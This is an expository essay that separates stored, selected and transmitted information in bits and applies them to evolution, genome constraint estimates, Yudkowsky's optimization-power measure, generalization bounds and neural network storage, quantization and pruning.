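# Stored, selected and transmitted information in evolution and neural network training

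## Three quantities measured in bits

The bit is the standard unit of information, and people apply it to both genomes and artificial neural networks. A genome is the whole DNA sequence of an organism, shaped by natural selection over many generations. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. During training, a procedure called gradient descent sets these weights. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a working genome or a working set of weights, so writers on evolution and on artificial intelligence compare the two processes. They often count the bits in the genome and in the weights, and conclude from the counts that one process optimized harder than the other.

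At least three quantities are measured in bits: how much a medium can store, how improbable the result would have been without selection or training, and how much the result depends on the particular environment or data that produced it. These quantities can differ widely for a single genome, and a process that ranks above another on one of them may rank below it on a different one.

### Bits, entropy and divergence

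In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) took the word "bit", short for "binary digit", from J. W. Tukey. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. N such devices can store N bits, because together they have 2^N possible states and log₂(2^N) = N. A site in a DNA sequence holds one of four nucleotides (A, C, G or T), so it can store two bits.

The bit measures storage capacity, but it also measures what someone learns. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so learning a fact that had a one-in-four chance of being true yields two bits, because it halves the remaining possibilities twice. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) compares the two senses to the capacity of a one-litre bottle and the water in it, which may be only half a litre. A binary digit that is almost always 0 takes up one bit of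 storage but conveys very little information on average.

*Entropy* is the average of log₂(1/p) over all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

If an urn yields marbles of four colours equally often, the entropy is 2 bits per draw, and recording each draw takes two binary digits. If the colours come up with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, using shorter codewords for more common colours (1, 01, 001, 000) reduces the average to 1.75 digits per draw, which equals the entropy. No lossless code has a shorter average length, so entropy measures both uncertainty and compressed length.

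The same sum works on DNA. Adami (2011), in *The Use of Information Theory in Evolutionary Biology*, took 33 verified sequences of an *E. coli* gene for transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to make proteins. At position 28, five had A, 17 had C, five had G and six had T. The entropy of that position is about 1.765 bits, a little under the maximum of 2.

*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler, and also known as relative entropy) compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

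D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes of P with a code built for Q. Someone who wrongly believes the marble colours are equally likely uses two digits per draw when an average of 1.75 would be enough, so the divergence is 0.25 bits. It is zero only when P and Q are identical, and D(P‖Q) generally differs from D(Q‖P).

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains in X once Y is known. Position 41 of Adami's gene has an entropy of about 1.795 bits, and knowing position 28 removes 0.64 bits of it on average. Knowing position 28 also removes all the uncertainty about position 42, because the two nucleotides pair in the folded molecule and must be complementary. Mutual information is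 symmetric, so knowing position 42 removes as much uncertainty about position 28 as the reverse. It is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent (*An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience*, 2011).

### Natural selection and gradient descent

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ in heritable ways. Mutation supplies new variants, and recombination shuffles existing ones. Variants with higher fitness, meaning those that leave more offspring on average, tend to become more common. They don't always do so, because frequencies in a finite population also change by chance, a process called genetic drift. If all fitness differences vanished, mutation, recombination and drift would continue. Biologists call this neutral evolution, and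 it is the usual model of what a genome would look like without selection.

Gradient descent works on one set of weights at a time, with no population and no deaths. The weights start at random values. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight, and each training step shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of data, and training repeats the step many times. Evolution and gradient descent both start from a state that doesn't depend on how states are ranked, by fitness or by loss, and move toward better-ranked states.

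### Stored, selected and transmitted information

Let G stand for the genome or the weights, and E for the environment or the training data.

*Stored information* is either the number of bits G can hold (its capacity) or the length of G's shortest practical encoding. These are different quantities, so a claim about storage has to specify one of them. Both can be measured without knowing how G came about, and a random string fills its medium as fully as a useful one.

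*Selected information* measures how improbable a result is under a stated baseline, the distribution of outcomes without selection or training. For a single outcome, it is minus log₂ of the baseline probability of doing at least as well. For a process with several possible outcomes, it is the KL divergence of the actual distribution of outcomes from the baseline distribution. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use the divergence, with neutral evolution as the baseline. If selection specifies n nucleotides exactly and leaves the others random, they count 2n bits. They relate this to repeatability, since a replicate population under the same conditions would end up with the same nucleotides at the n selected sites and probably with different ones elsewhere. For the human genome, they put the conceivable maximum at about six billion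 bits but think the true content is likely far smaller.

*Transmitted information* is the mutual information I(G;E) between the environment or data (E) and the resulting genome or weights (G). It measures how much an observer could learn about E by reading G, and does not refer to parents copying their genes to offspring. Calculating it requires a set of possible environments and a probability for each. If only one environment is possible, transmitted information is zero however strong the selection, because the observer already knows the environment.

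A pair of toy processes separates these quantities.

Process A acts on 100 binary sites. Without selection, each site is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. Selection fixes ten of the sites and leaves the other 90 random. There are four equally likely environments, and selection fixes the same ten sites in a different pattern in each.

The capacity is 100 bits. In any one environment, selection confines the outcome to 2^90 of the 2^100 possible sequences, so a random sequence would fit with probability 2^−10, or one in 1,024. That makes 10 bits of selected information, and the KL divergence gives the same figure. For the transmitted information, consider an observer who does not know which environment holds. Four sets of 2^90 sequences are possible, 2^92 in all, so the entropy is 92 bits. Once the observer learns the environment it drops to 90. The difference is 2 bits, just enough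 to pick out one environment in four. (The other eight selected bits narrow the ten sites down to the four patterns that some environment calls for.)

Process B has 20 binary sites, and selection fixes eight of them to a different pattern in each of 64 equally likely environments. The capacity is 20 bits, the selected information is 8 bits, and the transmitted information is 18 − 12 = 6 bits.

| | Process A | Process B |
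|---|---|---|
| Binary sites | 100 | 20 |
| Sites that selection fixes | 10 | 8 |
| Equally likely environments | 4 | 64 |
| Stored information (capacity) | 100 bits | 20 bits |
| Selected information | 10 bits | 8 bits |
| Transmitted information | 2 bits | 6 bits |

A has more stored and selected information than B but less transmitted information, so which of them "contains more information" depends on the quantity being measured.

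Changing A can alter one of the three quantities without altering the others. Adding another thousand random sites raises the capacity by a thousand bits but leaves the other two quantities unchanged. Removing three of the four environments reduces the transmitted information to zero, while the selected information stays at 10 bits. If stored information is measured by encoding length instead, selection reduces it. Someone who knows the four patterns but not the environment needs an average of 92 bits to record an outcome of A, compared with 100 before selection, and nearly all of those 92 bits describe random sites.

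The baseline matters just as much. Suppose mutation in process A is biased, so that without selection each site reads 1 three-quarters of the time. Matching an environment that requires ten 1s then takes only about 4.2 bits of selection, because chance would produce that pattern about 5.6% of the time. Matching one that requires ten 0s takes 20 bits, nearly five times as many, even though the sites and the precision are the same.

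Published terms do not always match these three quantities. Adami defines the information a protein carries about its environment as the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy that remains in a given environment. For process A, this formula gives 100 − 90 = 10 bits, which is the selected information, although "information about the environment" sounds like transmitted information. The formula compares the actual environment with no constraint at all, whereas mutual information compares it with the other environments that could have occurred.

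### Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power

Much of the discussion of bits of optimization goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which proposed a way to score any process that steers the world toward some outcomes and away from others. The score requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure over the space of outcomes. If the space is finite, the measure can be a simple count. The optimization power in bits is minus log₂ of the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the process achieved.

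*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later post on the same problem, gives the example of achieving the second best of eight outcomes, which scores 2 bits because two of the eight are at least that good. The post also replaces the count of outcomes with an explicit default distribution, so the score becomes minus log₂ of the default probability of doing at least as well.

This is the single-outcome form of selected information. In process A, a sequence's rank depends on how many of its ten sites match the pattern the environment favors. A perfect match scores 10 bits. A sequence with nine matches scores about 6.5 bits, because 11 of the 1,024 possible patterns (the perfect match and the ten with one mismatch) do at least as well. The capacity of the medium affects the score only through the baseline, and the other environments that were possible do not affect it.

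Changing either ingredient can change the score arbitrarily. Any sequence from process A, even a purely random one, scores the full 100 bits under a preference ordering that ranks that sequence alone at the top. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could know that a random-looking run of 30 coin flips was not what some mind had wanted. He answered that a hypothesis about preferences is justified only if stating the supposed optimizer's goal and power shortens the total description of what happens next. For evolution and gradient descent, the obvious orderings are fitness and training loss, and an analyst should choose them before looking at the result.

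The baseline is harder to specify. Yudkowsky describes it as the probabilities in the absence of optimization, but commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether that is enough to determine it. One pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score for having a taco depends on what counts as the default, and finding the right default is "the entire problem, basically". Another replied that the measure was always relative to a prior, and expresses how surprised someone would be if they believed there was no optimizer. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it leaves the choice of prior to whoever does the measuring. Neutral evolution is a reasonable choice for genomes, as is random initialization for networks, but the definition doesn't require either.

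The single-outcome form also differs from the KL divergence in that it counts lucky outcomes. Without selection, a binary site with one preferred state lands on that state half the time and scores 1 bit, so its average score is half a bit, while the KL divergence is zero. If selection holds the site in its preferred state three-quarters of the time, the average score is 0.75 bits and the divergence is only about 0.19 bits. The divergence also requires no preference ordering, since any departure from the baseline counts. But calculating it requires the whole distribution of outcomes over many runs, and the history of life on Earth is a single run.

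### What "optimization pressure" leaves open

The measure does not capture effort, though many readers wanted it to. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined a machine whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next flip. The machine could vaporize the coin, then build a shell of power collectors around a star to keep checking that the coin was gone, and it would still score slightly less than one bit. Another commenter compared two tasks that each require ten million binary digits as output. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ, which leaves two solutions and gives a score of 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. This task scores lower because far more outputs qualify, yet it is plainly the harder job. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people spot the short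 program that solves it, and that it would be the harder of the two for someone guessing at random against a black-box tester.

His reply is consistent, but it also shows that the number is a poor measure of the work a search takes. Two searchers that reach the same outcome get the same score, even if one needed a thousand trials and the other a trillion. When the forum LessWrong reran the post in 2012, a reader asked whether the measure should be a rate, in bits per second. The objection was that a rate would be proportional to clock speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

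"Optimization pressure" is also used in several senses. In the comments under that post, the person with the coin uses it for the score itself. Another commenter uses it for the total over repeated runs, so a machine that solves an eight-state puzzle twice has a power of 3 bits and exerts 6 bits of pressure. A third equates pressure with effort, roughly the number of passes through the training data times the computation each pass requires. "Optimization power" has more than one meaning too. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use it for an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, which is a property of the agent and not of any one result.

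The claim that evolution applied more or less optimization pressure than gradient descent cannot be checked as it stands, but each of the three quantities gives a version that can be. For stored information, the question is whether a genome holds more bits than a set of weights, measured by capacity or by shortest practical encoding. For selected information, it is whether selection pushed genomes further from neutral evolution than training pushes networks from their random start, and the answer depends on what counts as "as good". For transmitted information, it is how much of a genome would have differed in another environment, compared with how much of a trained network would have differed with other data. Processes A and B are reason enough not to expect evolution or gradient descent to come out ahead on all three.

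## How the three quantities constrain one another

Process A had 10 bits of selected information but only 2 bits of transmitted information, while process B had 8 bits selected and 6 bits transmitted. One equation explains both differences and limits how large each quantity can be.

Let W be the final genome or weights, D the environment or training data, and Q the baseline distribution of W. KL(P‖Q) denotes the divergence of P from Q, since D now stands for the data.

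### Splitting selected information into two parts

Let P(W|d) be the distribution of outcomes over many reruns in environment d. The selected information in d is then:

KL(P(W|d)‖Q) = Σ P(w|d) log₂ [P(w|d) / Q(w)]

Now suppose the environment could have been any of several, each with probability P(d). An observer who doesn't know which one held would expect a mixture of their outcomes in those proportions. This is the pooled distribution, P(w) = Σ P(d) P(w|d). Multiplying and dividing by P(w) inside the logarithm splits it in two:

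log₂ [P(w|d) / Q(w)] = log₂ [P(w|d) / P(w)] + log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

The last step is to average over outcomes and environments. The average of log₂ [P(w|d) / P(w)] is the mutual information I(W;D). The other logarithm does not contain d, so its average depends only on the pooled distribution and equals KL(P(W)‖Q). Therefore:

average over D of KL(P(W|D)‖Q) = I(W;D) + KL(P(W)‖Q)

Selected information is transmitted information plus a shared part, KL(P(W)‖Q), which the process would produce in any environment. Xu and Raginsky (2017) state this equation for learning algorithms and an arbitrary Q in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*.

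In process A, the pooled outcomes cover 2^92 of the 2^100 sequences evenly, so the shared part is 8 bits and 10 = 2 + 8. In process B, they cover 2^18 of the 2^20 sequences, so the shared part is 2 bits and 8 = 6 + 2. There can be a shared part even if no site has the same value in every environment. The four patterns in process A could differ at each of the ten sites, and someone who knows the process but not the environment could still rule out 1,020 of the 1,024 patterns.

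Only the shared part of selected information depends on the baseline Q, so people who disagree about the baseline will disagree about selected information but can still agree on transmitted information. The shared part is zero when Q is the pooled distribution, so transmitted information is the minimum selected information over all baselines. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) defines mutual information as this minimum.

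### Upper limits and their exceptions

A KL divergence is never negative, so transmitted information cannot exceed selected information averaged over environments. This limit need not hold for each environment separately. If one of two environments exerts no selection on the genome, its selected information is zero, but the genome may still provide information about whether that environment was present.

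The limit also assumes that the baseline is the same in every environment. Suppose mutation favours 1s in a hot environment and 0s in a cold one, the two environments are equally likely, and there is no selection in either. Selected information is zero when measured against each environment's own neutral distribution. But counting the 1s in a long genome would reveal which environment it evolved in, so the genome carries nearly one bit of transmitted information. Random initialization usually avoids this problem because it happens before the network sees any data.

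Capacity sets a second limit when the store is finite and the baseline is uniform. A store of C bits has 2^C states, and the divergence from a uniform distribution over them is C − H(W|d), where H(W|d) is the entropy that remains among reruns in environment d. Selected information therefore cannot exceed C, and it reaches C only if every rerun ends in the same state. Averaging over environments and combining this with the earlier equation gives a full account of the store:

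capacity = transmitted information + shared part + average entropy among reruns

For process A this is 100 = 2 + 8 + 90, and for process B it is 20 = 6 + 2 + 12.

The second limit applies to capacity but not to encoding length, because selection can fill a store with a pattern that takes very few bits to describe. Transmitted information cannot exceed capacity, the entropy of the environment H(D), or H(W), the average encoding length for someone who knows the process but not the environment. None of these three limits involves a baseline.

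Selected information can exceed capacity when the baseline is non-uniform. In the version of process A with biased mutation, matching ten 0s took 20 bits of selection, although ten binary sites can store only 10 bits. If mutation left a site at 0 only once in 1,024 times, holding that site at 0 would take 10 bits. The maximum selected information is log₂(1/q), where q is the baseline probability of the least likely state. Transmitted information still stays within capacity, so the excess must come from the shared part.

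Selected information can also exceed storage capacity when weights are treated as continuous. If a weight can take any value in a range, the probability of hitting one exact value is zero, so the selected information for an exact match is infinite. An analyst has to choose a tolerance to get a finite number. For example, suppose a weight starts at a uniformly random value between −1 and 1, and the network behaves the same only if the weight is within 2^−20 of its trained value. Random initialization lands that close with probability 2^−20, so the selected information is 20 bits. If the computer stores the weight in 16 bits, selected information exceeds capacity by 4 bits.

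The excess arises because this baseline treats values as different even when they are stored as the same 16-bit number. If the baseline were uniform over the 2^16 storable values, the 16-bit limit would hold again. With the continuous baseline, each halving of the tolerance adds one bit per weight, or a million bits for a network with a million weights that all need the same precision.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that random initialization has about a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing close enough to the trained weights of Pythia 31M, a small language model. That probability corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, whereas the model's 31 million weights take up just under a billion bits at 32 bits each. The method tends to underestimate the probability, so the true number of bits may exceed the weights'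 storage by less, or not at all.

Transmitted information can also become infinite when the data and the weights are both continuous and the data fully determine the weights (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023, *Generalization Bounds*). Rounding the weights to a finite number of values makes the information finite, and adding noise to them can do the same.

### Cases where the quantities come apart

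Four imaginary processes show how far apart the quantities can be. Each has a store of 1,000 bits and a uniform baseline.

In the first process, a genome of 500 nucleotides evolves neutrally. All sequences are equally likely in every environment, so the genome stores as much information as it can but contains no selected or transmitted information.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the next case, it is so strong that it overwhelms the effect of the data, and 125 eight-bit weights always end at exactly zero. The baseline probability of that outcome is 2^−1000, so the process has 1,000 bits of selected information. All of it is shared, because the weights contain no information about the data. Xu and Raginsky use an algorithm of this kind in one of their proofs. It produces the same w for every dataset, and its divergence from the baseline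 is log(1/Q(w)). A biological counterpart is a gene that every possible environment would favour equally.

Suppose two environments are equally likely, and selection fixes 1,000 binary sites in a different pattern in each. Selected information is 1,000 bits, but transmitted information is 1 bit, because the environment determines only which of two patterns is fixed. The other 999 bits come from the rule that assigns a pattern to each environment, and that rule is the same in both. Transmitted information is still 1 bit even if the two patterns differ at every site, so counting the sites that would have been different in another environment can overstate it a thousandfold.

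If a process copies the results of 1,000 fair coin flips from its environment into its store, the flips fully determine the outcome. Selected and transmitted information are therefore both 1,000 bits, whether or not those bits are useful.

| Process | Capacity | Average encoding length | Selected | Shared part | Transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral genome | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
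| Extreme weight decay | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two elaborate patterns | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
| Copied coin flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The encoding lengths are for someone who knows the process but not the environment.

### One history, many possible environments

Calculating transmitted information requires probabilities. For a small network, an experimenter can obtain them by drawing new training sets from the same source and training again. Life on Earth had only one history, and nobody knows which other histories were possible or how likely each one was.

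The choice of possible environments determines how the selected bits divide between transmitted information and the shared part. If process A has only one possible environment, all 10 selected bits are shared. With 1,024 equally likely environments, one for each pattern, all 10 are transmitted. The division also depends on the environments' probabilities. If one of the original four has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, transmitted information falls from 2 bits to about 0.24.

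One response is to specify the probabilities in a model, as Rivoire (2015) does in *Informations in models of evolutionary dynamics*. In this model, the environment changes randomly from generation to generation, and organisms can respond to the type they inherit and to a cue from the environment. Rivoire assumes that the environment is stationary and ergodic, meaning that its statistics do not drift and that averages over one long history match averages over all possible histories. If so, one long history is enough to estimate the probabilities.

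The assumption is reasonable for a run of wet and dry years, but much less so for the whole history of life, in which oxygen built up in the atmosphere and organisms kept changing the conditions that later organisms faced. Rivoire's measure also differs slightly from transmitted information. He defines the value of information as the increase in long-term growth rate that it makes possible. This value equals the mutual information in a simple betting model, but can be lower or higher in other models.

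Transmitted information is easier to estimate for narrower questions. If a species of fish lives in many separate lakes, the lakes provide a real distribution of environments, and a biologist can ask how much information a genome carries about the lake it came from. The answer covers only differences between lakes and leaves out information about conditions common to all of them, so adding up such answers would not give the transmitted information for evolution as a whole.

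Large networks have a milder form of the same problem. Engineers have only one internet on which to train language models, but they can train separate models on different samples of it.

### One outcome, many reruns

Selected information raises a similar difficulty even when the environment is certain. The KL divergence covers many reruns, but an observer usually has just one genome or one trained network. The improbability of that exact outcome is log₂(1/Q(w)), and its average over reruns is larger than the divergence:

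average of log₂(1/Q(w)) = KL(P(W|d)‖Q) + H(W|d)

Every exact sequence in process A has a baseline probability of 2^−100, or 100 bits of improbability. Selection accounts for only 10 of those bits. The other 90 come from accidents at the random sites, which would turn out differently in a rerun. The improbability of an exact genome therefore overstates selection, because it includes these accidents.

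Using the probability of doing at least as well instead removes the accidents, but it can miss some of the divergence. If every rerun ends in a set S of acceptable outcomes, the divergence is at least log₂(1/Q(S)), and equals it only if the reruns spread over S in the same proportions as the baseline. Process A meets this condition, so both measures give 10 bits. If some quirk of the process also made the other 90 sites come out the same every time, with no effect on fitness, the divergence would rise to 100 bits, but the probability of doing as well by chance would still be one in 1,024.

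Hledík and colleagues note that the divergence of a trait, or of fitness itself, is a lower bound on the divergence of the genotype. This bound can be useful because the genotype's divergence is much harder to estimate directly. The corresponding bound for a single outcome holds only if the process succeeds reliably, because a single outcome can also score highly by luck.

Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M is a single-outcome measurement because it describes the region around one trained network. Training runs from other random starting weights would generally end outside that region, so the figure does not measure the divergence over reruns.

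### Information in generalization bounds

Machine-learning theorists use all three quantities to bound overfitting, measured by the generalization gap, which is the network's expected loss on new data minus its loss on the training data. The bounds below assume that the n training examples are independent draws from one source and that losses lie between 0 and 1. Information is in nats, the unit based on natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

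The simplest bound involves stored information. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, starts with a finite set of M predictors. With probability at least 1 − ε, the gap for every predictor in the set is at most

√(ln(M/ε) / 2n)

A store of C bits can hold any one of M = 2^C predictors, so ln M is its capacity in nats. Alquier attributes this term to having to learn which of the M predictors is best.

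PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replace ln M with a KL divergence. The analyst chooses a distribution Q over weights, called the prior, usually without reference to the training data. In one version given by Hellström and colleagues, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data d:

average gap ≤ √((KL(P(W|d)‖Q) + ln(√n/δ)) / 2(n − 1))

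The average here is over the weights that training might produce from d. If the prior is the random initialization, the KL term is the selected information.

Xu and Raginsky's bound uses transmitted information. The size of the expected gap, averaged over training sets as well as training runs, is at most

√(I(W;D) / 2n)

The equation for splitting selected information connects this bound to PAC-Bayes. If the prior is the pooled distribution, the shared part is zero and the average KL term equals the mutual information. A flat prior adds a divergence, which is the shared part. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) identifies the pooled distribution as the best prior for a bound on the average gap. *Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) uses the same prior to derive a mutual-information result from a PAC-Bayes bound.

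The four 1,000-bit processes show how much the choice can matter. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the high-probability bounds hold with 99% probability. The capacity bound allows a gap of up to 0.59 for all four processes. For extreme weight decay, PAC-Bayes with a uniform prior also allows 0.59, while the mutual-information bound gives exactly zero. Zero is correct, because weights that do not depend on the data cannot overfit. For the two elaborate patterns, PAC-Bayes again allows 0.59, and the mutual-information bound allows 0.019. In both cases, the shared part loosens the PAC-Bayes bound although it contributes nothing to overfitting.

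The pooled distribution depends on the source of the data, which is unknown in practice. This is a problem for Xu and Raginsky, who want an algorithm that minimizes training loss plus a penalty proportional to I(W;D). They replace I(W;D) with the average divergence from a distribution Q that they choose, which is at least as large by the equation. The solution is the Gibbs algorithm, which picks weights w with probability proportional to Q(w)e^(−βL(w)), where L(w) is the training loss and β controls how strongly it counts. The expected gap for this algorithm is at most β/2n, so raising β favors low training loss more strongly but loosens the bound.

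Neither type of bound gives a guarantee for one particular trained network. Xu and Raginsky's theorem bounds an average over possible training sets, but Hellström and colleagues observe that someone with a single dataset usually wants to know about that dataset. PAC-Bayes bounds come closer because they hold for most draws of the data, but they still average over the possible weights. "Single-draw" bounds cover one dataset and one trained network, but they require stronger technical conditions.

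These results are all upper limits on the generalization gap. The limit rises with the amount of information, and once it exceeds 1 it guarantees nothing, though the network may still generalize well. A network with little information can also perform badly. One with all its weights at zero has no generalization gap on average, because it does equally badly on training data and new data.

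## What genomes and weights can store, and what they do store

### The human genome in bytes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, according to *Genome Compression Against a Reference* (Laud, Menghani and Keralapura, 2020). That figure counts only one of the two copies in most cells. At two bits per base pair, the capacity is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes (MB). Many writers round to 3 billion base pairs, which gives 6 billion bits, or 750 MB.

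Genome files are often much larger than this because a text file uses eight bits for each letter. In *Reference Based Genome Compression*, Chern, Ochoa and colleagues (2012) worked with a 2,991 MB file of James Watson's genome. Writing each letter in two bits would shrink it to about 748 MB. The general-purpose compressor gzip only shrank it to 834.8 MB, because gzip looks for repeated strings within a short window of text, and neighbouring stretches of DNA seldom repeat exactly.

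Compressors designed for DNA do better than two bits per base, but not by much. *DNA-COMPACT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2013) reached 1.720 bits per base for bacteria and 1.838 for yeast, savings of 14% and 8%. At the yeast rate, a human genome would take about 710 MB, although human DNA has more repeats and should compress further. Later gains have been small. *JARVIS3* improved on its predecessor by an average of 1.2% over ten datasets, including the complete human genome.

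Random sequences don't compress, so DNA's resistance to compression does not show that it is dense with useful content. The part that does compress need not be useful either. Mutation produces some nucleotides more often than others and duplicates whole stretches of DNA, so even neutral evolution leaves compressible patterns.

A human genome takes about 700 MB to encode on its own, but a hundredth of that or less if the decoder already has another human genome, because any two people's genomes differ by less than 1%. Chern and colleagues reduced Watson's genome to 6.99 MB by recording how it differed from a reference sequence. A similar program, DNAZip, needs about 4 MB, and Laud and colleagues reduced that by 11%. None of these files can be decoded without the reference.

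### How much of the genome is under constraint

Biologists estimate how much of the genome matters to fitness by comparing species. If mutations at a site harm their carriers, selection tends to remove them, and the site changes less over millions of years than it would under neutral evolution. Biologists call such a site evolutionarily constrained.

The largest comparison of mammals comes from the Zoonomia project, which aligned the genomes of 240 species. In *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023) scored each human base by how much it had changed across the alignment. They compared these scores with those of ancestral repeats, old repetitive DNA that serves as a stand-in for neutral sequence. From the excess of slowly changing bases, they estimated that at least 332 million bases, or 10.7% of the human genome,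 are under constraint. Earlier estimates ranged from 3% to 12%.

Most of those 332 million bases cannot be identified individually. When Christmas and colleagues allowed 5% of the flagged bases to be false positives, they identified 101 million, or 3.26% of the genome. Allowing 20% false positives raised the share to 7.56%. Four-fifths of the 101 million lie outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, and half have no function listed in a major catalogue of functional DNA.

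Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, calculates the constrained share as 11.6% by dividing the same 332 million bases by a genome length of 2.85 billion. He also notes that an earlier study, which accounted for constraint found only in some lineages, estimated 253 million constrained bases.

The choice of species also affects the result. At one common threshold, *Identification of constrained sequence elements across 239 primate genomes* reports constraint across primates at 3.1% of human bases and across mammals at 7.1%. Part of the gap is probably due to lower statistical power in the primate comparison, since primates have had less time to accumulate the changes that show which sites are free to vary.

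Variation among living people provides a separate check. Harmful mutations stay rare in a population, so an excess of rare variants in a region is a sign of selection. In *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of fitness effects to this pattern. They estimated that about 9% of mutations in the noncoding genome are harmful, meaning that they reduce fitness by more than one part in 100,000. The estimate falls to 7.7% after a correction for bias in the method.

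That is close to the Zoonomia share, but the two methods pick out partly different bases. The 5% of noncoding sites most strongly conserved across mammals account for only about 14% of the harmful mutations. Di and colleagues suggest that selection has shifted over time, so a site can matter in humans even if it did not matter in most other mammals. Most of the harmful mutations are also only weakly harmful.

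### Why constraint does not measure capacity

Constrained bases and bases that are free to vary each store two bits, and cells copy them in the same way. If selection stopped, the constrained share would eventually fall to zero, but the genome's capacity would stay at 6.2 billion bits. The constrained share is measured against neutral evolution, so it is evidence about selected information.

At two bits each, the 332 million constrained bases would hold 664 million bits, or 83 MB. This figure assumes that selection preserves one particular nucleotide at every constrained site and has no effect anywhere else.

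Neither assumption holds. Some constrained sites tolerate more than one nucleotide, and a site that accepts two of the four equally often has only one bit of selected information. In the other direction, Hledík and colleagues point out that weak selection can spread a single bit across many sites, none of which looks strongly constrained. (The figure of 25 MB that sometimes appears in these debates comes from an argument about how much selection can maintain against mutation, not from a count of bases.)

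Estimates of constraint also depend on the neutral baseline. A site may have changed little because mutations rarely occur there. Ponting notes that the Zoonomia methods did not correct for known differences in mutation rate between large regions of the genome. In *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star*, Ye, Benegas and colleagues (2026) address this problem for a neural network that predicts nucleotides from aligned genomes. They adjust each prediction using mutation patterns at sites they are confident are neutral, so that the adjusted predictions mostly reflect selection.

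Counting bases can also miss selection on the length of a sequence. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a study of the roundworm *C. elegans*, found that selection removes most large insertions, deletions and rearrangements, even between genes. The study suggests some DNA may act as a spacer between a gene and its switch. The specific bases in such a spacer might not matter, as long as it is the right length.

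### "Transmitted" in the genomic bottleneck

Some neuroscientists use genome size to argue about how brains develop, and their use of the word "transmitted" can be confusing. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) describe genome size as an approximate upper bound on the information "transmitted from generation to generation". They mean the copying of DNA from parent to offspring, so the limit is the genome's capacity. It has nothing to do with transmitted information in the sense of I(G;E), the mutual information between genome and environment.

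The argument depends only on the storage limit. *C. elegans* has a genome of about 100 million base pairs, or 200 million bits. A table of the connections among the worm's 302 neurons would take at most about 90,000 bits, plus a few more per connection to record strengths, so the genome has ample room for it. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a list of its connections would take at least 10^15 bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold. They conclude that the genome must instead encode wiring rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which can produce a network of any size.

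### File size and unused capacity in networks

The storage capacity of a neural network is easier to calculate, because it is the number of weights (or parameters) multiplied by the number of bits per weight. A language model with 8 billion parameters at 32 bits each takes up 32 gigabytes (GB), about 40 times the capacity of the human genome. A 16-bit format halves the file size to 16 GB.

*Quantization* goes further by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that language models can keep much of their usefulness at fewer than 2 bits per parameter. At 2 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model would fit in 2 GB. The other 30 bits of each 32-bit weight hold the finer digits of its value, which affect the model's behaviour only slightly.

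The finer digits may still have been necessary during training, because a single training step often changes a weight by far less than the gap between two rounded values. How much of the capacity counts as unused also depends on how much loss in performance is acceptable. A quantized model that keeps "much of" its usefulness has lost some of it, and may have lost rare facts that a standard test doesn't cover.

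*Pruning* removes weights, usually by setting the least important ones to zero. If the network still works, it did not need a separate number in each of those positions. The file must also record which weights remain, which slightly reduces the saving. If engineers prune 90% of a million 16-bit weights, the surviving values take 1.6 million bits and a list of their positions takes about 470,000 more, so the file shrinks by a factor of about 7.7 rather than 10.

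Shuvaev and colleagues achieved much greater compression in an experiment modelled on the genomic bottleneck. Their main network had about 600,000 parameters and learned to recognize handwritten digits. A second, much smaller network acted as its genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the main network and output the strength of the connection between them.

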